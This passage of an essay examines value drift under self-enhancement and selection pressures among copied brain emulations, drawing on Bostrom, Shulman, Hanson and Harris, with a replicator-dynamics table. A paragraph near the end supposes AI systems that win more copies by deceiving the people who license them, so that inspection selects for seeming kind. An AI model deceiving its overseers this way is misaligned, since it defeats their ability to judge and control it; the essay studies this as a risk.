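The essay admits that ordinary people are bad at staying stable when they suddenly gain power, and it offers no principled way to choose people who would do better. Knowing about a problem may also help little without a way to fix it. The essay gives the example of people with depression, who often say they want to enjoy what they used to enjoy but don't know how.

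People may also know themselves less well than the argument requires. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they secretly swapped the pictures before asking for reasons. Volunteers missed most of the swaps and readily explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down. Enhancement might improve self-knowledge, but it might also make people better at inventing explanations.

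Even perfect self-knowledge would not prevent small changes from adding up. Suppose a woman can take a treatment that improves her concentration but makes her care 2 percent less about strangers. She understands this exactly, thinks the trade is worthwhile, and keeps accepting further treatments like it. After 50 treatments, her concern for strangers is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, of what it was. After 100, it is about 13 percent. She would have refused the whole series at the start, even though she approved each treatment when she took it.

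She could prevent this by comparing each new version of herself with the original instead of the previous version. If she had ruled out losing more than a tenth of her concern, she would have stopped after five treatments. A commenter on the essay suggests keeping an earlier version of oneself to examine the new one and reverse the change if necessary. An emulation could do this. The new version would have to stay honest with its examiner, the commenter adds, and small parts should be replaced one at a time, with continual thought about how to do it safely. There may be no formula that guarantees success.

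A fixed original is also a poor judge of some changes. Blackford points out that if our ancestors had been better at predicting the future, they might have prevented changes that now seem good, such as the weakening of many sexual taboos. Similarly, a man's earlier self, who had never met a foreigner, might object to his later friendships with foreigners. With better introspection, an enhanced person can see how much she has changed and perhaps why. But she still has to decide which of her earlier selves should have a veto, and she will use her present values to decide.

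### Minds that make copies

Koene thinks competition favours minds with a consistent reward mechanism directed at survival. A mind that edited itself into permanent bliss might stop working and lose its income, while a rival that still worried about money would keep working. Selection can therefore reverse the effects of self-modification in a population, as other people replace those who chose it.

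In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom described two scenarios this could lead to. In one, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their thinking to specialized software because it works better, until the civilization is complex and productive but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, minds remain but do nothing except work. Music, humour and play may once have helped people by advertising their health and wit to mates and allies. If a mind could advertise its abilities with a reliable test certificate instead, those pastimes would only take up its time. Bostrom presented both scenarios as possibilities to guard against and did not claim that either was likely.

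Brain emulations would make such selection much faster. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, draws on the economist Robin Hanson's argument about wages. Suppose an emulated accountant earns 10 dollars an hour and the computer that runs her costs 2 dollars an hour. Copying her is profitable, so the copying continues, lowering accountants' wages and raising the price of computing until an hour's wage barely covers an hour's computing. A rival who gets 5 percent more done can then offer 5 percent more for the computers, and the original accountant can no longer pay for the one she runs on.

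Shulman explains how a company could gain such an advantage. It could save an emulation at her best, rested and interested, then start a fresh copy from that moment for every short job and delete the copy when the job was done. This might multiply her output severalfold, but only if the copies accepted deletion. The company could also try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands of copies and use the best-performing copy as the template for the next round.

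Shulman concludes that "superorganisms" would dominate an unregulated market. These are groups of related copies whose members willingly sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Hanson disagrees in his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He points out that values are shared closely within small units such as organisms and firms but much less within nations, which suggests that sharing values gets harder as groups grow. Copies that learn different jobs can't easily merge what they have learned, and a mind built for total loyalty might be less mentally agile. He thinks property rights and contracts would provide most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. For example, before copying herself, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer cover its expenses.

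Hanson's objections are convincing against the idea that a single superorganism would take over the economy. They are less convincing as reassurance that emulations would keep human motives, since he accepts that there would be some selection for minds that peacefully agree to such terms. An emulation who can't bear the thought of ending will have fewer copies than one who doesn't mind, whether she belongs to a superorganism or signs a contract.

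### Two types of mind

A small difference is enough. Suppose 99 percent of emulations are of an ordinary type that likes to stop work for music in the evening, and 1 percent are of an eager type that feels no wish to stop. Each week an ordinary mind leaves 1 running copy on average, and an eager mind leaves 1.01. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, reviews the standard rule for how shares change:

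*x*′ = *xf* / *f̄*

Here *x* is the eager type's current share, *f* is the number of copies each eager mind leaves, *f̄* is the average across all minds, and *x*′ is the eager type's share a week later. In the first week, *f̄* is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1.01, or 1.0001, so the eager share rises from 1 percent to about 1.01 percent. The last column of the table shows how long the same change would take if minds were copied once per human generation of 25 years.

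| Rounds of copying | Eager share | Time at one round a week | Time at one round a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 3% | 2 years | 2,500 years |
| 200 | 7% | 4 years | 5,000 years |
| 300 | 17% | 6 years | 7,500 years |
| 462 | 50% | 9 years | 11,550 years |
| 924 | 99% | 18 years | 23,100 years |

If computers ran short and their owners shut down a tenth of the minds of each type, these shares would stay the same. Enjoyment does not appear in the formula either, so the eager minds would spread at the same rate whether they loved their work or felt nothing.

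The example assumes that copies resemble their originals. Harris shows that if minds redesign their descendants every time, average success in copying may not rise, since each version might design a slightly worse one. He proves that it does approach the highest reachable level if that level is finite and every mind has at least some fixed chance of starting a line just like itself. An emulation saved as a file comes close to meeting the second condition. Saving a woman's emulation to protect her values from drift therefore also makes selection more reliable, whether the file preserves her kindness or her willingness to work all night.

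### What becomes of reproductive success

Emulations have no DNA to pass on. If they came to do most of the world's work, a gene's share of the next human generation would have little effect on which minds existed or what they wanted. But natural selection would continue, acting on files instead of chromosomes. Its "utility function", loosely speaking, would still be relative success at being copied, and selection could run hundreds of times faster.

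Genes would still matter among enhanced people with biological bodies, though parents might choose many of their children's genes. Pearce calls these choices a new kind of selection pressure and expects them to favour happy and intelligent children. Those children would not necessarily have more children themselves. He also notes that a plea for everyone to stop having children must fail, because only the people who reject it would produce the next generation. Similarly, if some parents edited their children to want large families, that desire could spread within a few generations, because contraception has made it so important to fitness.

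Selection might then produce a mind whose main goal is to leave descendants, which it never did in human ancestors. Those ancestors needed proxies such as sweetness and sex partly because none of them understood what led to descendants, but an emulation could. An emulation that wanted only to make as many copies of itself as possible would not waste money on music or be satisfied with a comfortable life, and it could work out what the market rewarded. Enhancement could thus restore the link between motives and reproductive success, though the resulting motives would hardly be human.

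### What it would take to stop

Selection of this kind depends on lasting differences in how many copies minds make. A government could remove the difference by allowing each person one running copy, or it could tax the type that copies faster. In the example, removing about 1 percent of the eager minds' copies each week would hold their share steady.

A rule in only one country might not last. Shulman expects an economy of emulations to double perhaps every few weeks, so a country that allowed unlimited copying could quickly become much richer and better armed than its neighbours. They would then have to adopt its policy or accept its power. He therefore thinks control would require a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a single decision-making authority at the highest level, which could be a world government or a binding agreement among states. It would have to exist before minds spread through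 space, where nobody could enforce its rules.

The enforcers' values would also have to stay stable. Shulman suggests inspection teams made up of copies from every party to a treaty, with each copy regularly returned to a saved state so that its loyalties could not drift. He recognizes that the same method could staff an appalling and permanent dictatorship. He therefore recommends choosing and testing the first emulations very carefully, because later ones might inherit any flaws they had.

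The way inspectors decide who may be copied could also make matters worse. Harris considers AI systems that get more copies partly by being useful and partly by deceiving the people who judge them. If the two advantages add together, selection favours both. Basing the decision on an objective test would reduce the reward for deception, but no such test exists for kindness. A bureau that tried to license only kind emulations might gradually fill the world with emulations who were good at seeming kind.

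Finally, coordination has to start while the people who want it are still numerous enough. If every copy in the example had a vote and voted for its own type, a limit on copying would pass easily in the fourth year, when eager minds made up 7 percent of the population, but would fail in the tenth.
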